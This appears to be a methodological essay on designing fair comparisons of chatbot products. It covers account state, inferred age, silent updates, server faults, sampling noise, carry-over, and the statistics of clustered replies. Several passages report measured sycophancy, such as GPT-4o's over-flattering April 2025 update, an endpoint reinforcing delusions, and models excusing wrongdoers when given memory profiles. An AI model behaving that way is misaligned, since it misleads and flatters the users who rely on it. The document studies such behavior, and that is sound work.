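The subscription plan is easier to check because the user can see it. In December, Plus users could choose the Medium and High thinking levels but not Extra High, which Pro users had. A comparison of "ChatGPT at its highest setting" with another product would depend on the plan. Logged-out users could not use GPT-5.6 Sol.

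Usage limits, features and search results can vary by location, which can affect a test. A tester can record the country and whether a VPN was on, but can't see how the product uses that information. Wang and colleagues kept the location constant by sending everything through one network, so they did not measure its effect.

### Inferred age

ChatGPT estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the estimate is based on signals such as the general topics the user talks about, the times of day they use ChatGPT and how long the account has existed. The estimate can place an account in the teen version, ChatGPT for Teens, even if the user gave an adult's date of birth.

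ChatGPT's teen version takes extra care with subjects such as graphic violence, romantic roleplay and unhealthy dieting. An evaluator might open an account and ask 50 questions about dieting while posing as a series of 15-year-olds, then ask similar questions as adults. If the first set leads ChatGPT to classify the account as a teenager's, the questions asked as adults may get more cautious answers. Opening a new chat for every question would not prevent this carry-over, because the age category belongs to the account. ChatGPT could then look more cautious than a competitor given the same questions.

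Users can see which age category OpenAI has assigned to their account, unlike most conditions the provider controls. The category appears under "Age" in the account settings, and OpenAI sends an email and shows a prompt when an updated age prediction moves an account into the teen version. An evaluator should check the category before and after each session, especially if nobody reads the test account's email.

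Adults can also verify their age, after which OpenAI stops predicting it for that account. But this requires a live selfie, an identity document or both, and some accounts don't have the option. Using separate accounts for teenage and adult personas is simpler. Accounts in a later study that repeats the same steps might still get a different age category, because OpenAI says it continuously refines the prediction model.

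### Updates under the same name

In the tests of delusional conversations described earlier, Kirgis and colleagues used an API endpoint called gpt-5-chat-latest. They ran the tests in early October 2025 and compared the results with those of SpiralBench, the automated benchmark their study was based on. SpiralBench had tested the same endpoint in mid-August, shortly after GPT-5 came out. To make the comparison fair, Kirgis and colleagues kept only the 14 opening messages that both tests used, and GPT-5 graded the replies in both.

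In August, the endpoint showed roughly 10 times as much negative behavior, such as reinforcing delusions, as positive behavior, such as pushing back. By October, the ratio had roughly reversed, so the August results no longer described how the endpoint behaved.

The October ratio depends partly on the grader, and is only about 2.6 to 1 when calculated from the human graders' scores. Nobody reported human grades for the August conversations, so the direction of the change is better established than its size.

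With 14 conversations in each test, chance is unlikely to explain such a large reversal. A change in the simulated user or the grading is also unlikely to explain it, because GPT-4o scored about the same in both tests. But the comparison can't show whether OpenAI changed the weights, the instructions or something else. It also doesn't show directly that ChatGPT changed, because the August test used only an API endpoint that was supposed to match ChatGPT.

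Kirgis and colleagues go too far when they write that such changes make attention to safety benchmarks "practically for naught", because the August and October tests both found GPT-5 less sycophantic than GPT-4o. Evaluators using the API can also avoid many such changes by calling a dated snapshot. ChatGPT's model menu instead offers names such as "Latest" and "GPT-6".

Sometimes a version is available only briefly. Kirgis and colleagues recount that an update in April 2025 made GPT-4o so flattering that many users called it unusable, and that OpenAI withdrew the update after a week. A study that tested ChatGPT during that week and another chatbot a month later would have compared the second product with a version that no longer existed. Users noticed this update because the change was extreme, but they might not notice one that lowered accuracy by three points.

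Changes outside the model can also lower quality. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributed a month of user complaints that Claude had become worse to three changes in its programming tool Claude Code and two related products.

| Change | In effect (2026) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Faster but slightly less capable |
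| Bug that deleted earlier reasoning after an idle hour | March 26 to April 10 | Forgetful and repetitive |
| Hidden instruction to keep replies short | April 16 to 20 | 3% lower on one evaluation |

The problems did not affect the API, so ordinary API benchmarks would not have detected them. Claude Code notified users of the lower default, and they could raise it again. They could not change the hidden instruction, which asked for final replies of at most 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic added the instruction on the day it released Claude Opus 4.7, so the results of anyone who tested the new model in Claude Code right after its release reflected both the model and the instruction.

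With the second change, a tester's own schedule could affect the results. After a session had been idle for more than an hour, the product was supposed to delete old reasoning once, but it did so again at every later turn. An evaluator who took such a break during a long programming task would have measured worse recall than one who worked straight through.

Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause of this bug, partly because two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. It also missed the damage from the short-reply instruction during several weeks of internal testing. An outside tester, with fewer questions and no access to the code, would have been much less likely to find either.

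### Faulty servers in 2025

The servers that run a model can fail even when the model and its instructions stay the same. In August and September 2025, three faults lowered the quality of Claude's replies, as Anthropic explained in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025).

| Fault | Models and dates | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong type of server | Sonnet 4, from August 5; fixes from September 4 to 18 | Some replies were worse |
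| Misconfigured servers | Opus 4 and 4.1, August 25 to 28; Sonnet 4, August 25 to September 2 | Thai or Chinese characters appeared in some English replies, and some code had syntax errors |
| Compiler bug | Haiku 3.5, August 25 to September 4; probably some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 requests | The most probable next token sometimes dropped out of the choices |

The routing fault was harder for a tester to spot than Chinese characters in an English answer, because a misrouted reply might only be a bit worse than usual. The fault affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. A routine change on August 29 increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on August 31, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

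The routing was "sticky", so after one request went to the wrong server, follow-up messages were likely to go there too. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message.

This matters more to an evaluator than one would expect from the 16% figure. Suppose a faulty server makes answers 10 points less accurate and receives 16% of requests, so the average loss is 1.6 points. If the provider routes each of 100 questions separately, most tests will lose roughly that much. If all 100 go to the same server, 84% of tests lose nothing and the other 16% lose 10 points. An evaluator running one of the affected tests could ask every question five times in the same session and get consistently poor answers, which would look like a reliable result.

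McAllister describes only follow-up messages, so it is unclear whether opening a new chat would have moved a user to another server. Spreading the test over several sessions and days would have been a better precaution than relying on new chats.

The share of requests affected by the routing fault also varied by platform. It was at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that also offers Claude, and less than 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. Someone who compared Claude's own website with Bedrock on August 31 could have mistaken a temporary fault for a lasting difference between a consumer app and an API.

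Anthropic also had trouble finding the faults. According to a passage quoted by Willison, its evaluations missed them partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. On September 12, more than five weeks after the first fault began, Anthropic's public incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), announced that the company had identified the causes. Researchers who tested Claude in August could easily have submitted their study to a journal before then.

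### Time of day and server load

Users sometimes suspect that providers serve a weaker model when traffic is heavy. Anthropic said in its 2025 account that it never reduces model quality because of demand, time of day or server load. This is a company's statement about its own product, and it doesn't cover other providers.

Wang and colleagues checked whether accuracy varied with the time of collection. For each system, they first predicted whether a reply was correct from the benchmark, the route and the question. They then added the time and calculated how much the prediction improved:

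Δ*R*² = *R*²<sub>with time</sub> − *R*²<sub>without time</sub>

*R*² is the share of the variation in correctness that the prediction accounts for. Including a separate effect for each hour of the day added at most 0.11% to *R*², and including one for each weekday added at most 0.04%.

Even the 0.11% for GPT-5.3 Instant is not evidence of an effect. Giving each hour its own effect adds 23 parameters to the statistical model, and these will fit some of the noise. With 6,818 replies and the variation between runs that Wang and colleagues report, chance alone would add about 0.1%.

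The check is less good at ruling out small effects. If a share *q* of the replies comes from hours when accuracy is lower by *d*, those hours account for about

*q*(1 − *q*)*d*² / [*p*(1 − *p*)]

of the variation, where *p* is the overall accuracy. GPT-5.3 Instant scored about 83% through the interface. If it did five points worse in a quarter of its replies, the hours would add about 0.33%, which should stand out. A loss of two points would add only 0.05%, which could easily go unnoticed.

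Wang and colleagues had timestamps for 50,173 replies, about half of the study's total. That count fits one route rather than both, so their check for daily and weekly patterns may not cover the API. The check could also miss faults like those of August 2025, which don't follow such a pattern.

A fault on a single date would be especially hard to find because the team ran most benchmarks over only a few days. All of the WinoGrande tests on ChatGPT took place on March 8, 2026, so a fault in ChatGPT that day would have affected every run of those questions, and the analysis would have treated the questions as harder.

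GPT-5.4 Thinking lost 19 points on WinoGrande in the interface that day, the study's largest ChatGPT gap. GPT-5.3 Instant lost 7.4 points on the same benchmark and day. A temporary fault in the app could explain both losses, but WinoGrande may also be unusually sensitive to the interface, since Claude Sonnet and both Gemini systems also did worse on it in the interface on other dates. Repeating the 133 questions on another day would have helped separate the two explanations.

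### Search, filters and display

When web search is on, the answer depends on both the provider and the rest of the web. If an evaluator asks ChatGPT about a drug on Monday and asks Gemini on Friday, only Gemini can find a safety warning published on Wednesday. Citations show some of the pages behind an answer, and the evaluator can save those pages but can't restore Monday's search results later. Turning search off, where the product allows it, removes this problem.

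Routing can make comparisons of how models handle sensitive conversations misleading. Kirgis and colleagues note that in October 2025, OpenAI said it might route users in sensitive situations from GPT-4o to GPT-5 or a reasoning model. An evaluator comparing how GPT-4o and GPT-5 respond to distressed users could therefore have received GPT-5's answers in both conditions and concluded that the models were equally safe.

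The way ChatGPT displays answers also changed with GPT-6. A feature called Intelligent UI can add visuals and interactive elements, and ChatGPT may begin a response while it is still thinking, then add more detail. A program that saves only text could miss a dose shown in a chart, and one that stops at the first pause could miss the later detail. Users can choose "Simple" under "Visual answers" to reduce visual elements, but some may still appear.

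### Why identical prompts get different replies

Even if the provider changes nothing, the same prompt can produce different replies, mainly because the model samples tokens at random. Setting the temperature to zero makes it always pick the most probable token, which should give identical replies, but in practice small differences remain because of rounding in the computation.

Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Adding the same three numbers in a different order can then give a different total:

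(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 100

100 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 101

In the first line, each 0.4 disappears when the computer rounds 100.4 to 100. In the second, the two small numbers make 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101.

A language model does an enormous number of additions for every token, and their order can depend on the hardware, the program and the batch, which is the group of requests that a server processes together. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the service, so their traffic can slightly change the numbers the model computes for a tester's prompt.

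Server load can cause small rounding differences in a model's calculations. These usually don't affect the reply, but if two tokens have probabilities of 40.01% and 39.99%, a rounding difference can reverse their order. The model then continues from a different token, and the rest of the reply may differ as well. Server load can therefore change an answer without making the model any worse on average.

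The compiler bug in Claude involved both rounding and batches. According to McAllister, parts of the system worked at different precisions and could produce different results for which token was most probable. A shortcut for finding the most probable tokens also gave completely wrong results for certain batch sizes. The same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next. Ordinary rounding is far less harmful, but the bug shows that the batch can affect a reply.

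Wang and colleagues ran four models through APIs three times each on BBQ and HellaSwag, with reasoning turned off. Pairs of runs matched on whether an answer was right between 97.8% and 100% of the time. Disagreement averaged about 1% at temperature zero and about 2% at 0.7, so removing the deliberate randomness eliminated only about half of it. The figures don't show whether the rest came from rounding or from something else on the servers. They also understate how much the text varied, because two different explanations with the right answer count as a match.

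Unlike carry-over, random variation doesn't depend on what the tester asked before. When a tester repeats questions in used and new accounts, random variation makes replies differ within each group, while carry-over creates a difference between the groups.

Detecting a small difference takes many replies. For an 80% chance of finding a difference *d* at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

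*n* = 15.7*p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

independent replies, where *p* is the accuracy. If *p* is 80%, finding a five-point difference takes about 1,000 replies per group, and a 20-point difference takes about 63.

The evaluator should also alternate between the two groups instead of finishing one before starting the other. Otherwise, an update or a faulty server could affect only the second group and be mistaken for carry-over.

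## Designing a fair comparison between models

One chatbot may score higher than another because it is better, or because the tests differed in the accounts used, the timing or the earlier questions. Researchers who audit search engines (test them from outside, without access to the code) faced this problem more than ten years ago, and most of their solutions also work for chatbots.

### Control accounts in a search-engine audit

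In *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (2017), Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues studied how Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo tailor results to the user. In experiments from fall 2012 and spring 2013, they noticed that one Google search could affect the next. When they searched from Boston for "hawaii" and then for "urban outfitters", a clothing chain, the results included the chain's stores in Hawaii as well as Boston.

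To find out how long the effect lasted, they used two browsers. In the first, they searched for one word, waited, and then searched for a second. In the other browser, they searched only for the second word. For "test" followed by "touring", the two browsers shared about seven of ten results when the wait was under 10 minutes, and the first browser showed pages about Turing tests. After 10 minutes the effect disappeared. Other pairs of words gave similar results, so the team waited 11 minutes between searches.

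Even identical accounts can get different results, for example because data centers hold slightly different versions of the search index. Each experiment therefore included a control account, set up exactly like one of the test accounts and running the same searches at the same time. Any difference between these duplicates had to be background noise. The effect of a feature, such as the user's location, is then roughly

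effect = *D*(test, control) − *D*(control, duplicate)

where *D* measures how much the results of two accounts differ.

In a pilot, two browsers with the same setup got almost the same pages from Google but in somewhat different orders (Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders, was 0.88). Without the duplicate browser, an auditor could have mistaken the reordering for personalization.

Hannák and colleagues also used controls with real users. Whenever one of 200 paid participants searched on Google, two fresh accounts ran the same search at the same time. The participants' results differed from a control's more often than the two controls' results differed from each other, by 11.7 percentage points. For 100 Bing users, the difference was 15.8 points.

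### Why an 11-minute wait doesn't work for chatbots

In *Domain-specific queries and Web search personalization*, Hoang, Spognardi and colleagues (2015) kept the 11-minute wait when they studied Google, citing the earlier work instead of measuring the effect again. This was risky even for a search engine, because Google could have changed in the meantime and Hannák and colleagues had found no carry-over on Bing or DuckDuckGo.

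That waiting time has no basis for chatbots. Carry-over between Google searches faded with time, but earlier messages stay in a chat until the tester opens a new one, and saved memories can stay in an account until someone deletes them. Waiting can even make carry-over more likely if a product takes up to a day to add a chat to its memory, as the older version of Claude does.

Another search audit, *Googling the Big Lie* (2024), cleared the browser's data after each query to keep earlier searches from affecting later ones. Clearing browser data doesn't remove a chatbot's account memory either.

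The two-browser experiment is still useful. An evaluator can ask question B after question A in some accounts and on its own in others, then compare the answers to B.

### Choosing the claim and the accounts

Suppose a consumer group wants to compare two chat products on 200 questions about medicines. Before testing, it should write down whether its claim will be about the models or the products. It can compare the models through dated API versions, giving both the same instructions, but it should compare the products through their websites or apps.

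A third option is to build a copy of the product through the API. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, point out that a copy is faster and probably cheaper to test but may not match the real chatbot. They warn that an audit of a copy may be meaningless if the auditors don't know the underlying model or the system prompt. Even a good copy can't show how the product's own filters would change a reply. The consumer group wouldn't know enough about either product to rely on a copy.

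The group should also use comparable subscription plans. Wang and colleagues used different plans and numbers of accounts for the three providers, so they compared each provider's app with its API, not the providers with each other.

Each product needs to be tested from several accounts, since a provider may run experiments on only some accounts. Wang and colleagues checked whether results varied between accounts by running the same 200 BBQ questions three times in each of three ChatGPT accounts. The accounts scored 93.9%, 90.7% and 93.8%, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1.83 percentage points.

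If products A and B each had three accounts with that spread, the 95% margin of error on the difference between their average scores would be about

2.78 × 1.83 × √(2/3) ≈ 4.2 points

The 2.78 comes from the *t* distribution, which allows for the fact that six accounts give only a rough estimate of the spread. A three-point lead for product A could therefore easily be due to which accounts the group happened to open. Adding accounts reduces the margin quickly at first:

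| Accounts per product | 95% margin on the difference |
|---|---|
| 2 | 7.9 points |
| 3 | 4.2 points |
| 5 | 2.7 points |
| 10 | 1.7 points |

Some of the variation between the three ChatGPT accounts is due to chance. Wang and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the accounts (*p* = 0.08), so their data don't show that the accounts behaved differently.

But that test didn't take into account that all three accounts answered the same questions. Hard questions lower every account's score, so chance should separate the accounts less than if each had answered a different set. The expected spread from chance is about

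√[(1 − *R*) / 2*n*]

where *R* is the test-retest agreement and *n* is the number of replies per account. With the 94.5% agreement that this system had on BBQ in the main test and 600 replies per account, the result is about 0.7 points. For the two Claude systems and the Gemini system in the same check, the formula gives 0.3 to 0.45 points, close to the observed 0.26 to 0.59. ChatGPT's 1.83 points is well above what chance would usually produce. The accounts may really have differed, though one bad session in the second account could also explain it.

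Close agreement between accounts doesn't prove that the test went as planned. Claude Sonnet scored about 84% in all three accounts, but 93.1% on BBQ in the main interface test. The paper doesn't explain the gap. The wrong model may have answered, since 84% is close to Claude Haiku's score, or the product may have changed between the two tests.

### Order, timing and repeats

If three people run the consumer group's test, each should use one account on product A and one on product B, so that a tester who makes more typing errors than the others affects both products' results equally.

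The group should draw a separate random order of the 200 questions for each tester to follow in both products. If all the testers used the same order, anything that happens late in a session, such as a switch to a weaker model, would always affect the same questions. Random orders spread the effect over all the questions. They don't prevent carry-over from one question to the next, so testers still need to start a new chat for each question and keep memory turned off.

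Each question should go to both products at nearly the same time, so that a news event or update is less likely to come between the replies. Hannák and colleagues ran the same searches from all their accounts at the same time, which also kept the accounts' search histories identical. Someone testing by hand can prepare the question in two windows, send both within a few seconds and alternate which product goes first.

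Repeating a question shows how much the answers vary by chance. Several accounts can submit the same question at the same moment, as the image-search audit *Detecting race and gender bias in visual representation of AI* (2021) did with 200 software agents across six search engines. This keeps changes over time out of the estimate, but a server fault at that moment could affect all the answers. The consumer group could have its three testers ask each question at the same time, then repeat the whole test on two other days.

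### Failures and a check for carry-over

A group comparing models should keep failed attempts in its data, because some products may fail more often than others. In *Auditing Source Diversity Bias in Video Search Results Using Virtual Agents* (2021), search engines sometimes detected the software agents and temporarily banned them. On average, 34 agents per query completed the routine on DuckDuckGo but only 17 did on Yandex, where the number ranged from 10 to all 34, depending on the query.

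The same could happen with chatbots, so the group should report each product's failures and how much those failures could change its score, as with retries.

Researchers should also check whether their resets worked. One way is to run the planted-detail check described earlier, using spare accounts that have the same settings as the test accounts, go through the same steps and receive a similar number of questions.

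A second check compares used accounts with new ones, as in the multiple sclerosis example. After the main test, the group chooses 30 questions whose answers might be affected by earlier questions and asks them in both kinds of account at the same time. This can reveal effects that a direct question about a planted detail would miss, such as a growing preference for short answers.

### Why 500 replies are not 500 observations

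If the group had instead asked 100 questions five times each in a single account, its 500 replies would have contained much less information than 500 independent observations.

One reason is that replies to the same question tend to be right or wrong together. If *N* is the number of replies, *m* the number of repeats per question and ρ the correlation between repeats, the effective number of observations is

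*N*<sub>eff</sub> = *N* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

The correlation follows from the accuracy *p* and the test-retest agreement *R*:

ρ = 1 − (1 − *R*) / [2*p*(1 − *p*)]

For GPT-5.3 Instant on BBQ in ChatGPT, accuracy was 93.9% and agreement 94.5%, so ρ was about 0.52. The 500 replies therefore give about as much information on accuracy as 162 independent ones. Repeating the same 100 questions more times could never raise that number above about 190. Asking 500 different questions once each would give a much better estimate of accuracy, though it wouldn't show how consistent the answers are.

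Repeating a judgment can add little information. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), models judged the same answers ten times each. On one benchmark, the ten judgments provided only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

The other reason is that all 500 replies share an account. They may also share experimental settings, stored memories and, if routing is sticky, a faulty server. If a product's accounts really differed with a standard deviation of 1.7 points (roughly ChatGPT's spread after removing expected chance variation), a single account could easily be three points above or below the product's average. Asking more questions would measure that account more precisely without bringing it closer to the average.

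Data from one account per product can't reveal this problem, because no statistical method can estimate from that sample how much accounts differ. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) makes a similar point about benchmarks that draw their problems from a few sources, when each group has only one source.

Dependence between replies also affects tests for rare harms. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that if 1% of a system's replies are harmful, a test needs 299 prompts to keep the chance of wrongly passing the system below 5%. This assumes that the trials are approximately independent. Repeating 60 prompts five times in one account would give 300 replies but wouldn't meet that assumption.

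For the analysis, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which account for related results. The method treats a cluster as a single observation if its replies are perfectly correlated, and leaves the standard error unchanged if they are uncorrelated. But with few clusters, the standard errors tend to be too small, as *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* warns. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compared several methods on small sets of clustered questions, and only a Bayesian model that included the clusters gave intervals with the right coverage at every sample size.

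With three accounts per product, a simple and fairly safe method is to calculate one average per account and compare the six averages, as in the 4.2-point example. That margin applies only to the 200 questions in the test. To say which product is better on questions about medicines in general, the group also has to allow for variation between questions. It could fit a model such as

score = product + question + (product × question) + account + error

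The term in parentheses accounts for product A doing better on some questions and product B on others. If A's lead comes from a dozen questions about one drug, this term correctly widens the margin of error.

### Resetting history or varying it

A full reset is best when the group wants to know how each product answers someone with no history. To find out what history does to the answers, it has to vary the history deliberately. It could give half of each product's accounts an invented history and leave the other half empty. The difference between the products' responses to that history is

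(*A*<sub>history</sub> − *A*<sub>none</sub>) − (*B*<sub>history</sub> − *B*<sub>none</sub>)

Suppose account history lowers product A's score from 85% to 79% and product B's from 84% to 83%. Testing only clean accounts would put A one point ahead, while testing only accounts with this history would put B four points ahead without showing why.

*The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025) created artificial user histories in three ways. The first used 100 random conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The second used the 100 conversations most similar to each test question, out of 478,000 from WildChat. The third used a short profile, such as a mayor working on public health, with five sentences about the person's life. Similar conversations are probably the most likely to change an answer, while random ones are better for testing whether unrelated history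 has an effect.

The evaluator should fix the histories before seeing any results. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) took its personas from survey data and had a language model act them out. It compared results within each persona, so any bias in how the model played them should largely cancel out.

Two chat products can't have exactly the same history, because each generates its own replies. The evaluator can send both the same user messages, and should check that each product has stored something from them. Otherwise, history may appear to have no effect only because the product never saved it.

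Hannák and colleagues tested whether an account's search history changes its later results on Google and Bing. Every day for 30 days, their accounts searched for 100 terms typical of an age group, income level or other demographic category, then ran 120 test searches. They found no effect beyond a short carry-over from one search to the next. This is weak evidence about chatbots with a memory feature designed to use past conversations, but it shows why an evaluator shouldn't assume that a history has an effect.

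### Terms of service, detection and cost

Software makes it much easier to send questions at the same time and in random order, but providers restrict automation. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) prohibit users from extracting output automatically or programmatically and from bypassing rate limits or protective measures. Individuals in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK have separate terms. Business accounts are restricted too, because OpenAI's *Business Terms* allow customers to extract data only as permitted through the APIs. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) prohibit access by bot or script unless the user has an API key or Anthropic has explicitly permitted it.

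Testing by hand avoids the ban on bots, but other rules still apply. Both companies forbid users to share their logins and require accurate information at registration, so an account in the name of an invented patient could break the rules even if a person types every question. Giving each tester their own accounts fits the rules better than sharing one login. A research team could ask the provider for permission to automate, but the provider would then know about the test and could, in principle, treat those accounts differently.

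Wang and colleagues acknowledge that terms of service could create legal or practical barriers to repeating their study. They paused for two hours whenever they reached a rate limit, and their software ended a session if the website blocked automation.

Attempts to avoid detection can distort the results. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) used proxy servers to make its accounts appear to be in the United States. TikTok banned one account after the first day because it seemed to be elsewhere, and the researchers replaced it. Hannák and colleagues routed searches through 22 rented Amazon servers in Virginia, but stopped using nine of them after finding that Google treated those nine as if they were in the UK. An ordinary connection in the country under study is safer, but the tester should still check which country the product detects.

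The time needed to collect replies also limits the design. With 200 questions, two products, three accounts per product and three repeats, the consumer group needs 3,600 replies. Collecting them by hand at two minutes each would take 120 hours, not including grading. Even with software, Jarin and colleagues needed about 400 hours over two months to collect roughly 3,800 conversations from five products.

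If the group can afford only a third of the replies, it should cut repeats before it cuts accounts. Asking each question once from each of three accounts still shows how much the answers vary, although the group can't tell whether that variation comes from differences between accounts or from chance. Using one account per product would save more money, but the group would be unable to estimate the margin of error from accounts.

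### What to record

Human testers don't always follow the protocol. In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, participants were supposed to start a new session for each question, but four of the chats they shared (13%) contained earlier conversation. The researchers could see this because they had the whole chats, not just the answers.

The template below includes details that existing reporting guidelines leave out, such as login status and fallback notices.

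| When | What to record |
|---|---|
| Before the test | Whether the claim is about models or products; the questions and their random orders; numbers of accounts and repeats; rules for failures; planned analysis |
| For each account | Product, plan and creation date; who uses it; memory and personalization settings; custom instructions; connected apps; any invented history |
| For each session | Date and time; login status; country, network and any VPN; device and browser; displayed model and mode; tools switched on |
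| For each attempt | Question number, repeat number and place in the order; exact prompt and time sent; reset used beforehand; whole chat, including sources; limit, fallback or error notices; whether the reply counts |
| After the test | Results of the carry-over checks; banned or replaced accounts; failures per product; scores by account as well as by product |

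## Whether a clean session represents real users

Careful resets give every product the same starting point, an account with no history. Such an account represents someone who has just signed up or turned memory off, but regular users seldom start without a history.

The example from the previous section shows why this matters. Account history lowered product A's score from 85% to 79% and product B's from 84% to 83%. If a share *w* of users have such a history, the average scores are

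A: 85 − 6*w*  B: 84 − *w*

The two are equal when *w* is 0.2, so A's lead with clean accounts would be misleading if more than one user in five had that history.

Some regular users' accounts do resemble a clean one. *Personalization in Practice*, by Wang, Beeghly and colleagues, reports that only 238 of 400 ChatGPT users in a field study had any saved memories in spring 2025. The other 40% could still have had custom instructions, and ChatGPT can now draw on much more than saved facts.

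### Thirteen prompts in 800 accounts

The largest test of this question is *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, by Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025). They recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Black women, Black men, White women and White men each made up a quarter of the group.

Participants logged in to their own accounts and made sure personalization was on. They then pasted 13 prompts into the chatbot, starting a new chat for each, and copied the replies into a survey. The researchers sent the same prompts through the API to the models the participants used, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

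Nine prompts asked for five recommendations each, for example of movies, haircuts or restaurants. One of the study's three measures of variety was entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p*<sub>*i*</sub> ln *p*<sub>*i*</sub>

Here *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the share of all recommendations that went to item *i*. For 100 replies with five items each, *H* is 1.61 if every reply lists the same five items and 6.21 if no item appears twice.

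Replies from users' accounts were more varied than API replies on all nine questions and all three measures. When asked which companies the user might like, the model named Tesla in 93% of API replies and Patagonia in 91%. In users' accounts, the figures were 35% and 37%.

The other four prompts came from benchmarks. Two were medical questions from MMLU, and two asked whether an everyday action was acceptable. Across users' accounts, the replies to one of the medical questions included all four answer options.

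### Three kinds of simulated user

Recruiting 800 people is expensive, so Wang, Ho and Koyejo also tried to imitate real users through the API, using the three kinds of artificial history described in the previous section. The random conversations ("History") stand in for old chats that a product might include. The conversations similar to the question ("Retrieval") stand in for the results of a product's search for relevant chats. The short profiles ("Profile") resemble a list of saved memories.

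The profiles tended to produce the most varied recommendations, even compared with real accounts. But the profiles could be unrealistic, because the researchers paired a random occupation with random personal details. A profile could describe a serving mayor who is also retired.

To test how much history could change a benchmark score, one study gave 514 MMLU questions to ten simulated History users and ten simulated Profile users. Scores varied more among these users than among ten plain API runs. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, every simulated user scored lower than every plain API run.

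The researchers compared this variation with score gaps on HELM Lite, a public leaderboard. Its top two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3, were 0.6 points apart, or about three questions out of 514. First and fifth place were 3.7 points apart, comparable to the variation between simulated users. The researchers concluded that personalization could "completely reorder model rankings".

The results don't fully support that conclusion. If ten users' scores span 3.7 points, their standard deviation is probably about 1.2 points, and their average is uncertain by only about 0.4 points. A leaderboard that tested every model with the same ten users would therefore be much more stable than the full range suggests. Its order would change if history affected some models more than others, but the team tested only two models this way, neither among the leaders it named.

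Another of their figures lacks a baseline. For 23% of the questions, GPT-4o mini gave at least one answer with the History users that had not appeared in ten plain runs. A second set of ten plain runs would also have produced some new answers. If the model picks an option with probability *q* each time, the chance that the option appears in the second set but not the first is

(1 − *q*)<sup>10</sup> [1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>10</sup>]

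This is about 25% when *q* is 7%. To measure how often this happens by chance, the researchers could have compared two sets of plain runs, as search auditors do with duplicate accounts.

### Why the field test doesn't isolate memory

A reply in a user's account differs from an API reply in more than memory. The website adds hidden instructions and may add tools or the user's location. Wang, Beeghly and colleagues studied the replies participants got when they asked for restaurants. After the team removed replies that listed only chains, 59% of ChatGPT's and 81% of Gemini's were for places near the user. A product can suggest nearby places without remembering any earlier chat.

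Through the API, GPT-4o mini never suggested a queer-targeted dating app, while ChatGPT suggested one to 14 of 77 queer users (18%). The researchers took this as a sign of minimal personalization. But ChatGPT recommended Grindr, an app used mainly by queer men, to 60 people, only two of whom identified as queer men. At most 14 of the 60 were queer users, so at least 46 of the other participants (14%) got the same suggestion. The difference between 18% and 14% could easily be due to chance. Most of these recommendations therefore probably came from some other difference between the website and the API, not from anything ChatGPT knew about the user.

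The benchmark results are even harder to generalize. Wang, Ho and Koyejo chose four questions whose answers already varied through the API, to avoid ones the model would always get right. This makes differences easier to find, but the results are weak evidence of how often history changes the answer to a typical benchmark question.

People also make mistakes when they copy text. The team checked 32 usable links to participants' chats and found one with incorrect content. At that rate, 400 participants would submit about a dozen wrong replies, enough to explain an answer option that turns up only a few times. Some participants didn't start a new chat for each question, and even those who did had memory on, so an early question could have influenced a later one.

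The sample may also be skewed. Of the 1,606 people who started the survey, 806 dropped out, some because they didn't want to create or log in to a chatbot account. People who worry about privacy may also be more likely to keep memory off, so the study probably underrepresents users whose accounts are closest to clean.

The study is good evidence that people get more varied recommendations in their accounts than a tester gets from the API, but it doesn't show how much of that variety comes from their history. The researchers could have isolated the effect of memory by having the same participants ask the same questions again with memory off.

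### Later tests of history

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, came closer to isolating the effect of history. Over two weeks, 38 US college students sent an average of 90 messages each to GPT 4.1 Mini through a chatbot website the researchers had built. The researchers then gave these histories to five models through APIs, so each model's inputs with and without history differed only in the added text.

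The models responded to ten personal conflicts adapted from the forum behind the AITA benchmark. Forum users had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every case. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the writer had done anything wrong. The models got either no history, the student's full conversations or a memory profile that a model had distilled from those conversations. Changes are in percentage points.

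| Model | Sycophantic replies without history | Change with full conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |

A test without history would have ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro as the least sycophantic of the five models, but with memory profiles, Gemini would probably have been more sycophantic than GPT 5.1.

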